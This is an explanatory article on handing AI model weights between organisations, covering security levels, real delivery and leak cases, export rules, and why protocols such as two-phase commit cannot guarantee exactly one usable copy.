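# Transferring AI model weights between organisations: extra copies, lost copies and how a handover is secured

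## What is handed over, and what counts as a usable copy?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set by training. A language model has a very large number of them, which it uses in a fixed series of calculations. The developer stores the weights as files, and anyone who has the files and suitable software and hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Organisations sometimes transfer these files to one another. A transfer can fail because an extra copy is left behind or leaks, or because nobody ends up with a copy that runs.

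### The files, and what has to come with them

Model weights are stored as ordinary files. For example, a user called aikitoria repackaged an older model as *Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411_sm89_tp8_fp8* on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The folder contains several files of 15.4 gigabytes each and a 10.4-kilobyte file called config.json. The large files hold the weights, and config.json records the model's shape so that a program can put each weight in its place.

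The receiver also needs the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model works on. With the wrong tokenizer, even intact weights produce nonsense. The receiver must also have inference code, which loads the weights and does the arithmetic, and accelerators, the specialised chips that run this code at a usable speed. For its Large 3 model, the French developer Mistral AI recommends an open-source inference program called vLLM and a helper library of its own in the model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. The vLLM setup page for the same model, vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, adds separate settings for the tokenizer, the configuration and the loading format, and is written for eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. The two pages give different minimum versions of vLLM, 1.12.0 and 0.11.0, so the receiver's engineers would have to find out which is correct.

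If the sender encrypted the files, the receiver also needs the keys to read them. Finally, the receiver needs permission to use the model as it intends. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral's licence for its newer Large 4 model lets companies run and modify the model and sell products built on it, but a firm that wants to offer the model to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence. Without one, a hosting company could not offer that service even if it had all the necessary files and chips.

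A usable copy, then, is a complete, uncorrupted copy whose holder also has the keys, software, hardware and permission to run it.

A thief needs less than a legitimate recipient does. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, lists only two things an attacker needs besides the weights: computing power to run the model, and the model's architecture, which the attacker may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. A thief does not need permission to use the model and can put up with a slow or clumsy installation. Leaving out the small accompanying files is therefore more likely to delay a legitimate recipient than to stop a thief.

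### How large the files are

Mistral Large 4, whose weights the company released on 29 October 2026, gives a sense of scale. It has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual learned numbers, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). At two bytes for each number, a common storage format, the sum is short:

- 1.05 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 2.1 terabytes
- 2.1 terabytes × 8 bits per byte = 16.8 trillion bits
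- 16.8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,680 seconds, or 28 minutes

That assumes a 10-gigabit-per-second link running at full speed without interruption. After ten minutes, the receiver has 750 gigabytes of data but no working model.

Large 4 uses about 52 billion of its parameters at each step, because it runs four of 128 specialised sub-networks, plus one that always runs. The four change from step to step, so a usable copy must include all the sub-networks, not only the most used.

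Storing each number less precisely shrinks the files. The official version of Mistral Large 4 in FP8, a format that uses one byte per number, takes just over 1 terabyte, and a smaller version takes about 610 gigabytes, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). Volunteers have compressed the model to about 298 gigabytes. The same article reports that the Hugging Face team ran the model on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at around 15 tokens (word fragments) a second. This must have been one of the compressed versions. Lautier writes in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral asks for four data-centre chips to run the 610-gigabyte version, and that nobody has published a measurement of how much the heavier compression reduces quality.

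This makes "usable" less clear-cut than the definition suggests. A speed of 15 tokens a second is useless to a company with thousands of customers to serve, but could be quite useful to someone who wants one dangerous answer. When the parties are checking whether too many copies exist, it therefore seems sensible to count every copy that somebody could plausibly get running, including compressed versions. When they are checking whether at least one copy is left, they should count only copies that somebody has actually run.

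This section uses Large 4 only to illustrate size. Anyone may download it, and RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The problem of extra copies applies to weights that their owners keep closed.

RAND treated the large size of closed weights as an advantage for the defender, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a stolen password. This holds where outgoing connections are slow or the owner deliberately slows them. But a handover needs a fast outgoing connection, which can carry the whole model out within half an hour.

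### Copying, moving and supervised use

Handovers differ in who should hold the weights afterwards. In a copy transfer, both sender and receiver keep them, while in a move only the receiver does. Under supervised use, the weights run on the receiver's machines but the sender keeps technical control, for instance because the decryption keys are stored in hardware that the receiver's staff cannot read. RAND lists "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organisation runs the model independently, among the five settings where weights need protection. Such a deployment is a copy transfer, regardless of what the contract calls it, unless something stops that organisation from reading the files.

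The move is the awkward case, because moving a file from one organisation to another means copying it and then deleting the original. The sender's machine reads the file and the receiver's machine writes the same values, which leaves the original unchanged. The copying and the deletion are separate acts in separate buildings, and either can fail without the other. A crate, by contrast, is only ever in one place, so an empty space on the warehouse floor is decent evidence that the sender no longer has it.

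Theft also leaves the owner's copy of the weights in place, so the owner finds nothing missing. The owner can't meaningfully get the stolen weights back either. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

Weights are easier to contain than know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Someone can give some of them away in a short conversation. Weights form a single digital artefact, so an organisation can at least hope to list every place they are stored.

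### Four end states and two properties

Once a move is over, there are four possibilities for who has a usable copy.

A move succeeds if only the receiver ends up with a usable copy. If only the sender has one, the move has failed harmlessly and the parties can try again. If both have one, the result is duplication, meaning a copy exists beyond those the parties agreed on. The same state would count as success in a copy transfer, so an observer who saw only the machines could not tell whether anything had gone wrong. If neither has one, the result is last-copy loss. This loss may be temporary, as when the receiver has the files but the key arrives a day late, or permanent, as when the sender has wiped its disks and the receiver then finds its own files corrupt.

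These four states describe only the copies held by the two parties. A thief could also hold a copy in any of them, even when the handover appears to have succeeded, and that copy also counts as duplication.

A good handover preserves two properties from start to finish. Let *U(t)* be the number of usable copies that exist at time *t*, and *A(t)* the number the parties have agreed to allow at that time.

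- Safety property: *U(t)* ≤ *A(t)* at every moment. There are never more usable copies than agreed.
- Availability property: *U(t)* ≥ 1 at every moment. There is always at least one usable copy.

"Safety" has a narrow meaning here and does not refer to how the model behaves. In a copy transfer, the two properties are easy to satisfy together because *A* rises from one to two and the sender still has a copy if the delivery fails. In a strict move, *A* stays at one, so the two properties together require *U(t)* to be exactly one at all times, and they conflict at the instant of the changeover. The parties can relax this requirement by agreeing on an overlap period in which both may hold the weights, so that *A* is temporarily two.

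How the parties define one copy matters in practice. A developer that serves a model to the public has it loaded on many machines and keeps backups, and a receiver may make compressed versions on the first day. If an agreement covers "one copy" without specifying which of these it includes, the parties may later disagree in good faith.

Encrypted files raise the other difficulty. If somebody steals the encrypted weights but not the key, that is already duplication, because an unagreed copy exists. The safety property still holds, because the thief cannot run the copy. An encrypted stray copy is still best treated as a continuing risk, because the property stops holding as soon as the key leaks.

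### Where today's vocabulary comes from

Most discussion of protecting weights uses a scale that RAND proposed in its 2024 report. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, collected 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. From this they derived five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system should probably withstand, and has a benchmark list of measures.

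| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Example of a measure at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encryption of the weights on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, the organisation's own staff | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
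| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

At SL2, RAND advises organisations to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems, and calls this a prerequisite for many other controls. At SL3, it adds that fewer people should have access. The reasoning is that a forgotten, poorly guarded copy makes strong protection elsewhere pointless, and "additional (less secure) copies" is one of the 38 attack routes RAND lists. A handover deliberately creates an additional copy. While both sides hold the weights, an attacker can target the side with weaker defences, so if a sender at SL4 delivers to a receiver at SL2, the weights are in effect protected only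 at SL2.

Not everyone follows even the older part of this advice. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own laptops, but expected the practice to fade. The talk is undated and the speaker named no company, so it is weak evidence of how common this is, but it suggests that a sender may not know how many copies it has before the handover begins.

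RAND's SL scale rests on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but far less on the higher levels. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens, while others thought that was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024 and said its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

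Later work has nevertheless built on them. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights adapts the framework into five parallel levels for know-how, and later standards, including one written for SL5, use its scale and terms. Simpler guidance, such as RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, repeats the basic controls: encrypting weights in storage and in transit, keeping them on secure servers, and restricting access by role.

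A handover has to protect weights from loss as well as theft, but RAND's 2024 scale focuses on theft. The study covers the theft, copying and imitation of weights, and treats availability as important but out of scope. Its overview of measures lists backup tools at SL1, under the protection of networks and other assets rather than under the weights. The SL5 measures include making lost keys impossible to recover and putting security well ahead of availability. Those priorities may be right against a hostile state, but they also mean that an organisation that has just received the only remaining copy can lose the model by losing one key.

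## When do organisations hand model weights to one another?

Organisations mostly hand over weights when the receiver cannot or does not want to use the model on the developer's servers. For example, a weapons laboratory keeps its machines off the internet, and a cloud company wants to run the model in its own data centres. Governments also test models before release, but it is often unclear whether they receive the weights. Little public information exists about transfers because companies tend to announce who will get a model but not how it will be delivered.

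### The delivery to Los Alamos

The fullest account of a handover concerns Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. On 30 January 2025 it announced an agreement with the company OpenAI to install OpenAI's latest o-series models, which reason through a problem before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) also said that Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. The parties had apparently not yet chosen a model. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI promised "o1 or another o-series model" and said it would work with Microsoft.

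Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026) describes the delivery. Its reporter, Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, writes that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, a newer model than the o1 named in January 2025, for installation on Venado. Keating describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no link to the wider internet, which may explain why the weights came by hand. But by his account Venado had not yet joined the secure network in May, so a download might also have been possible.

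The sources differ slightly on when Venado moved to the secure network. Keating writes that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research, and that the laboratory moved Venado in August so that they could use it for weapons work. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory said that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3, but gave no month. A move in the first weeks of August fits both accounts. But the machine may have moved earlier, and Keating may have taken the month from the announcement. In that case, the general research was shorter than he suggests or came before o3 arrived. The order of events (an agreement in January, a delivery in May, o3 running on a classified machine by late August) is more certain than the month of the move.

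Two smaller discrepancies matter less than they first seem to. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025), a newsletter item of 11 June, still announces the agreement to install the models, weeks after the briefcases had supposedly arrived. But it repeats the January announcement almost word for word, so it is poor evidence that the weights were late. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, issued its own version of the August notice, with "o-series" where the laboratory had written o3 (NNSA, 2025). OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirmed in December that the company had deployed reasoning models on Venado, but did not say which. The laboratory and Vox both name o3, but only Vox reports the May date and the briefcases.

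This was a copy transfer. OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April 2025 and continued to serve it, so the laboratory's copy was an additional one. Neither party has said whether the files in the briefcases were encrypted, how any keys were delivered, whether the laboratory checked the files against hashes (short values that change if a file changes), or what became of the drives. The number of copies carried is also uncertain, because the briefcases could have held parts of one copy or several whole copies.

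OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases", with advice from its researchers who hold security clearances. That gives the company a say in how the laboratory uses the model, but no technical control. On a closed network, OpenAI cannot monitor the model from outside or switch it off, unless the installation includes a hardware lock that neither side has mentioned. OpenAI also could not simply collect the drives to get its copy back, because American agencies generally treat storage that has been part of a classified system as classified. It would probably have to rely on the laboratory's word that the copy was gone.

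The three weapons laboratories also pass weights among themselves. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype they trained jointly because none of them could easily share its data. In each round, every laboratory trains the model on its own data and sends out the new weights. Software averages the three sets, and the laboratories start the next round from the result. Jen Gaudioso, who directs the computing programme at Sandia, credits a single memorandum of understanding that covers both data management and "weight-transfer protocols".

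This arrangement between three laboratories is the closest thing in the public record to a routine procedure for handing weights between organisations. It is easier than moving a model, because all three laboratories are supposed to hold the model and none has to prove that it deleted anything. Each round leaves an older set of weights at all three sites, and somebody has to decide whether to keep those.

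### Cloud companies as hosts

Commercial handovers to cloud companies are probably far more common. Amazon sells access to other developers' closed models through its Bedrock service. According to Amazon's documentation, the developer delivers the model to Amazon, which copies it into accounts run by Bedrock staff, with a separate account for each developer in each region. The developer has no access to those accounts. Amazon presents this as a protection for customers, because it keeps the developer from reading their prompts, but it also keeps the developer from counting for itself the copies of its weights.

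After such a handover, both the developer and the company receiving the weights hold them, with copies in every region where the service offers the model. Amazon publicly describes the separation of accounts, but its description covers customers' data in much more detail than the weights. It does not specify which Amazon employees could read the files or how a developer would confirm their deletion after withdrawing a model.

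A developer that rents computers from a cloud company keeps its weights on that company's disks. If it trains and runs the model in accounts it controls, it is still the weights' custodian, the organisation responsible for them. In practice, this differs from a handover in who can read the files, and the technical set-up determines that more firmly than a contract does.

Microsoft has stronger rights to OpenAI's models than an ordinary host would. Under an agreement with OpenAI announced in October 2025, it has rights to the models until 2032, including the model weights, according to the announcement. Letting a second organisation hold the weights gives thieves another place to attack, but it can also protect customers against losing the model if the first organisation fails. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and most of the staff threatened to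 leave, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told customers not to worry, because Microsoft had all the rights it needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

A government customer with classified work does not always receive the weights either. In early 2026 OpenAI agreed to provide models for the Pentagon's classified network. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026), OpenAI deploys them only through the cloud, runs its own safety software around them and puts none on devices in the field. The weights presumably sit in a data centre cleared for classified work, but the Pentagon does not appear to receive a copy that it can run by itself. OpenAI had apparently given Los Alamos such a copy less than a year earlier.

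### Buying a company or its models

Weights can change hands in a legal sense without anybody moving a file. When a buyer acquires a company's shares, the company still owns its weights and often keeps them on the same servers, with the same staff in charge. The danger comes when the two firms merge their networks, because more people gain access to the files and an old backup that nobody listed may end up with people who don't know what it is.

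In several well-known deals, the buyer took a licence and hired the staff instead of buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a Californian developer, and reportedly paid about $650 million, most of it for a licence to Inflection's models. Google made a similar arrangement with the chatbot company Character.AI that August. Both licences were non-exclusive, so the sellers could keep using their models, and any transfer of weights would have been a copy transfer. A licence does not by itself show that the weights were delivered, and neither pair of companies has said publicly how any files were moved or who checked them.

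A purchase of assets is different, because the seller gives up the model and may promise to delete it. Deletion would make the transfer a move instead of a copy. But the promise is usually a term in a private contract, so an outsider would have no way of knowing whether the seller had deleted the model.

### Testing by government institutes

On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main office for testing AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the agreements provide for evaluations before deployment. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and that CAISI said developers often "hand over" versions of their models with reduced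 safety guardrails.

That phrase could mean delivering the files, or it could equally mean opening a less restricted version on the developer's own servers, so that testers can send it questions without receiving the weights. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) adds that the tests will take place in classified environments. This makes delivery more plausible but doesn't prove it, since the Pentagon agreement shows that a developer can serve a classified network from the cloud.

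The word "access" is just as unclear. In its report on outside testing, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, defines a model as the trained network together with its architecture and weights (RUSI, 2026). It defines a system as a model with additions such as an interface and safety filters. Under those definitions, "access to a model" might mean access to the weights themselves, but most people who use the phrase mean that they can run the model.

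Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses the word in the same loose way. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities pass a threshold in a classified test. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk.

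The more natural reading of the order is that developers let officials use a model for a limited time, rather than give them its weights. The order never uses the word "weights", and it does not require an agency to return or delete anything after the 30 days, which would be a surprising omission if its drafters had expected agencies to receive the files. However, the safeguards it lists would suit a delivery of weights just as well, and the order does not forbid one.

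The detailed framework might settle the matter, but the government has not released it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the document in August. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner asks, among other things, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency, has a leading role in the programme. Its deputy director did not say which companies are taking part, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

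The British government also discloses little about which developers share models with it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a member of parliament asked which developers had given the UK's AI Security Institute early access to their models, the minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on testing. Developers have been a little more open. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had let testers from the British and American institutes use several versions of its systems, ranging from no safeguards to full safeguards. A company can give testers this kind of access without handing over the model weights.

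Access to one model also doesn't guarantee access to the next. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic did not offer the institute its Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026, while OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra before release. Unless a developer or an agency says otherwise, it is better to assume that a government tester was given access to a closed model rather than its weights, though this evidence doesn't rule out that some tester has held them.

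### When the recipient leaks the weights

Both leaks that RAND cited followed deliberate handovers. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers, whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. Meta asked some websites to take material down, but people had already copied the files widely.

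The usual explanation is that somebody with approved access passed the weights on. This is an inference, because Meta never publicly named a culprit, but it is a strong one given how many people outside the company had the files.

The Mistral case is clearer because the company explained it. In late January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered to customers but whose weights it had not published. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older model. The file was a compressed version, and Mensch said it had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help show where a copy came from.

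The Mistral weights leaked without being intercepted in transit, and Meta's probably did too. Armed guards and stronger encryption during the transfer would have made no difference, because the recipients were supposed to be able to read the files. Meta's scheme also shows that the risk grows with the number of recipients, because a company that sends readable weights to hundreds of outsiders relies on every one of them and on anyone else who can get into their computers.

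### Export rules

Sending weights abroad can count as an export, and for a few months in 2025 the United States had a rule specifically for exporting them. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, created control category 4E091 as part of its wider rule on the spread of AI. The category covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but not models whose weights anyone could download. Exporters would need a licence for transfers worldwide, with an exception for many transfers by companies based in the US or certain allied countries.

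Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the bureau announced that it would rescind all of it, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. This ended enforcement of the category before most companies had to obey it, but removing the text requires a formal notice in the Federal Register. A company sending closed weights abroad today would need to check whether any replacement covers them.

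American export law also has older, more general rules that never depended on 4E091. They restrict dealings with embargoed countries and blacklisted organisations, and exports that the sender knows will serve certain military or weapons uses. These rules can apply to weights as they do to other technology. The Los Alamos delivery was domestic, so it raised no question of shipping weights abroad.

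In June 2026 the government used its export powers on AI models in a different way. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later the government allowed it to release Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations.

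This order restricted who could use models running on Anthropic's servers, not the transfer of weights. A government that stops foreigners from using a model would presumably also object to a company sending them the weights, but that is a guess about policy, not a statement of law. The order is still relevant to handovers because a copy of the weights is usable only if its holder is allowed to run the model, and an official order can remove that permission overnight even if the files stay in place.

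### Copies, and no verified move

| Case | Who held the weights before | Who held them after | Type of handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2025 | OpenAI and, presumably, its cloud hosts | The same, plus the laboratory | Copy transfer |
| Joint training by the weapons laboratories | Each laboratory, its own version | All three, the averaged version | Repeated copy transfer |
| Bedrock and similar services | The developer | The developer and the cloud company | Copy transfer |
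| Inflection and Character.AI, 2024 | The developer | The developer and probably the licensee | Probably copy transfer |
| Government testing | The developer | Probably still only the developer | Probably access only |
| LLaMA, 2023, and Mistral, 2024 | The developer | The developer, its chosen recipients and then the public | Copy transfer followed by a leak |

None of these transfers was a verified move, which ends with proof that the sender has kept no copy. In most of them, the sender had no reason to delete its copy because it wanted to keep using or selling the model. Keeping a copy also explains how companies have managed with so little public procedure. If a delivery to Los Alamos had failed, OpenAI could have sent another copy. A sender that had to give up its own copy could not count on a second attempt.

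## Why can no order of steps guarantee exactly one usable copy?

To keep exactly one usable copy throughout a strict move, the sender's copy would have to become unusable at the same instant the receiver's becomes usable. The two organisations can coordinate only by sending messages, which can get lost. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for databases, and have proved that no sequence of messages solves it completely. The parties can still choose an order of steps that makes either an extra copy or the loss of the last copy much less likely.

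### A move, message by message

In this section, A is the sender and B is the receiver. There seems to be no published procedure for a verified move of closed weights, so the sequence below is an illustration made from standard parts.

1. Send: A sends B the weights and their hash.
2. Check: B writes the files to disk, computes the hash for itself and compares the two.
3. Acknowledge: B tells A that it has a complete copy.
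4. Delete: A stops running the model, deletes its copy and tells B that it has done so.
5. Activate: B, which had no permission to run the model until now, starts it.

In this confirm-first order, A deletes nothing until B has confirmed that its copy is good. Each step can still go wrong, even if both parties are honest and a crashed machine eventually restarts with its disks intact, as we assume for now.

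| What goes wrong | What A has | What B has | Who can run the model | What puts it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights go missing or arrive damaged | Intact copy | Nothing, or a faulty copy | A | A sends them again |
| B crashes during its check | Intact copy | Unchecked copy | A | B restarts and checks again |
| The acknowledgement goes missing | Intact copy | Intact copy | A | B repeats it |
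| A crashes before deleting | Intact copy on a dead machine | Intact copy | Nobody | A restarts and carries on |
| The notice of deletion goes missing | Nothing | Intact copy | Nobody | A repeats it |
| B crashes before activating | Nothing | Intact copy on a dead machine | Nobody | B restarts and activates |

The main advantage of this order is that at least one intact copy exists in every row. But if the acknowledgement is lost, or A crashes before deleting its copy, both parties have intact copies. B has no permission to run its copy, but only a promise prevents it from doing so, so a cautious count is two. In the last three rows, nobody can run the model, even though the files are safe.

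The parties could instead let B run the model as soon as its check succeeds. A missing notice of deletion would then do no harm, because B would already be running the model. But even when nothing goes wrong, both parties could run the model between B's check and A's deletion, so they would have to agree to this overlap.

B should write the weights to disk before it acknowledges them. If B acknowledges while part of the model is still only in memory, A may delete its copy just before B loses power. The automatic acknowledgements that network software sends are not enough, because they show only that data reached B's machine, not that B has stored it.

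### Deleting before B confirms

A could instead delete its copy without waiting for B. To make sure there are never two complete copies, A has to delete each file as soon as it has sent it. By the time B receives the last file, A no longer has the first. This delete-first order keeps the number of complete copies at one or zero.

If A deletes its copy before B confirms receipt, a single missing or damaged file can destroy the model. Suppose A sends 2.1 terabytes, the size of Mistral Large 4, as 140 files of 15 gigabytes each, and each file has a 0.1% chance of arriving damaged, a figure invented for this example. The chance that all 140 arrive intact is 0.999¹⁴⁰, or about 87%, so the parties would lose the model about one time in eight. In the confirm-first order, A would only have to send a few files again.

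As a compromise, A can send one file at a time and delete each one once B has confirmed it. No file disappears, and at most one file exists in both places at once. However, neither party can run the model during the transfer, and if B drops out halfway, each organisation has half a model and depends on the other for the rest. This might suit parties who fear an extra copy far more than an outage.

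### The two generals problem

Agreeing on a time to switch does not guarantee that the parties will avoid both an overlap and a gap. Suppose A sends the weights well in advance, and they agree that at noon A will stop and delete its copy and B will start. Modern clocks agree to within a fraction of a second, which is close enough, but each party still has to be sure that the other will go through with the switch.

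Suppose A proposes to hand over the model at noon. A can't safely delete its copy until it hears back, because the proposal may never have arrived. B agrees, but doesn't know whether its reply arrived. If it didn't, A will keep running the model, so B must not start. A therefore confirms that it got the reply, but doesn't know whether B received the confirmation. If B acknowledged it, B would be just as unsure whether that message arrived.

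E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber published this argument in 1975, using two groups of gangsters as the example. Jim Gray, a database researcher, gave the problem its usual name in 1978. In the familiar version, two generals are camped on either side of an enemy city. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

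The proof works by removing messages from a supposed solution. Suppose a procedure guarantees that either both parties switch at noon or neither does, whichever messages go missing. To be useful, it must allow at least one course of events in which both switch. Of these, take one in which the fewest messages arrive, counting the weights as a message. Say B sent the last message to arrive (if A sent it, swap the letters). Now suppose that this message goes missing, along with everything either party sends afterwards.

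- B has received exactly what it received before, and it cannot tell that its message went missing. So B still switches at noon.
- The procedure always works, so A must switch too.
- Both parties have now switched after one fewer message arrived. But the original case was supposed to have the fewest, which is a contradiction.

The only remaining possibility is that both parties switch even when no message has arrived. This cannot work for a move, because A would delete the model while B tried to start one it had never received, so no such procedure exists.

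The argument assumes that any message may go missing without the sender knowing, and that each party decides by fixed rules from what it has received. It also assumes that the parties must act by a deadline and want certainty that they will act together. Dahlin, in lecture notes for a computer systems course, points out that the problem remains even if every message gets through and no machine crashes. The parties can't be certain because they can't rule out a loss.

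High confidence is still possible without a guarantee. If each message has a 10% chance of going missing, and the losses are independent, then ten copies of the same message all go missing only once in ten billion attempts. But the losses may well not be independent, because a cut cable or a badly configured firewall stops all ten. Adding separate channels, such as a telephone and a courier, could make the risk that the theorem describes much smaller than the risk that somebody overlooks a backup.

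### Why repeating messages helps

The confirm-first order can finish despite the two generals problem because it requires less certainty. A general who attacks alone is beaten, so each must be sure the other will attack before he moves. In a confirm-first move, A needs to know only that B has an intact copy. One acknowledgement that reaches A is enough, and B doesn't have to know that it arrived. A can then delete its files without destroying the last copy, as long as B's copy stays intact.

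B repeats its acknowledgement until A answers. A deletes its copy and then answers every enquiry from B by confirming the deletion. If a message that is resent often enough eventually gets through, and crashed machines come back with their disks intact, the move finishes with B running the model and A without a copy. A only has to keep a short record of the transfer, so that it can still answer B after a restart.

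Nobody can say in advance how long this will take. Both parties have intact copies until the acknowledgement arrives, so a duplicate that should last minutes may last days, or indefinitely if B goes out of business before A hears from it. A then has to decide how long to keep its own copy, which depends on whether an extra copy or a lost model would do more harm.

A time limit doesn't solve the problem, because B can't tell whether A's machine has failed or only the line between them. If the parties agreed that B may start the model after hearing nothing from A for 24 hours, a broken line would leave both A and B running it. Gray described a similar failure in an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. When the telephone line between two computers breaks, each treats the other as down and keeps serving customers, so both may pay out the same ten dollars and their records no longer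 match. Gray concluded that a reliable system needs at least three computers.

### Two-phase commit

Databases have a similar problem when a transaction involves several computers. A bank transfer, for instance, may take money from an account on one machine and add it to an account on another, and the bank needs both changes or neither. The standard solution is two-phase commit, which adds a coordinator to the computers taking part. Gray and Lamport (2004) describe it in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*.

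In the first phase, the coordinator asks every participant to prepare. A participant that can't go ahead may still cancel. One that replies "prepared" has promised to carry out whatever the coordinator decides, so it can no longer cancel by itself. In the second phase, the coordinator decides. If every participant has prepared, it records "commit" on disk and tells them all. If any participant fails to answer in time, it tells them all to abort.

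For a move of weights, the states could have these meanings:

- A has prepared when it has stopped running the model but still has the files.
- B has prepared when it has a checked copy on disk that it doesn't yet run.
- If the coordinator commits, A deletes its files and B starts the model.
- If the coordinator aborts, A starts the model again and B deletes its files.

The coordinator's record on disk is the commit point, after which nobody can call off the handover. If B's files are encrypted, releasing the key can serve as the commit point instead.

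Under Gray and Lamport's rules, no participant can commit if another aborts, and none can reverse its decision once made, but participants may carry out the decision in any order. If A kept running the model until it received the order to commit, B might receive the order first and start the model while A was still running it. A therefore has to stop when it prepares, which leaves the model off until B receives the decision, even if every machine works. When B has received and checked the weights beforehand, this gap may last only as long as the messages and B's start-up take.

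The confirm-first move is in effect a two-phase commit with A as coordinator, although A goes on running the model while it waits for B's answer. Gray and Lamport count 3*N* − 1 messages for a two-phase commit with *N* participants, which makes five for A and B with a separate coordinator. Often the coordinator runs on the same machine as the participant that starts the transaction, so two of the messages stay inside that machine and three pass between A and B: "prepare", "prepared" and "commit". These correspond to the delivery of the weights, B's acknowledgement and A's notice of deletion.

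### When the coordinator fails

Two-phase commit has a weakness that database researchers call blocking. Suppose the coordinator crashes after A and B have both prepared. It may have decided to commit, decided to abort or not yet decided, and neither party can tell which. A can't safely restart the model, because B may have received an order to commit and be running it. B can't safely start the model either, because the coordinator may have aborted and A may be running it again.

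Both organisations may then have perfect copies of the weights, but neither is authorised to run them until somebody repairs the coordinator. A blocked database transaction keeps other customers from using the records it has locked, whereas a blocked transfer of weights stops the whole service that depends on the model.

If A and B can still reach each other, and one of them has received the decision, it can tell the other. If neither has received it, they might appoint a new coordinator. But the old coordinator may only have been slow, in which case its order to commit could arrive after the new one has ordered an abort. Gray and Lamport criticise a standard database textbook for failing to say what a participant should do when two machines both claim to be the coordinator. They argue that preventing this situation is as hard as the original problem.

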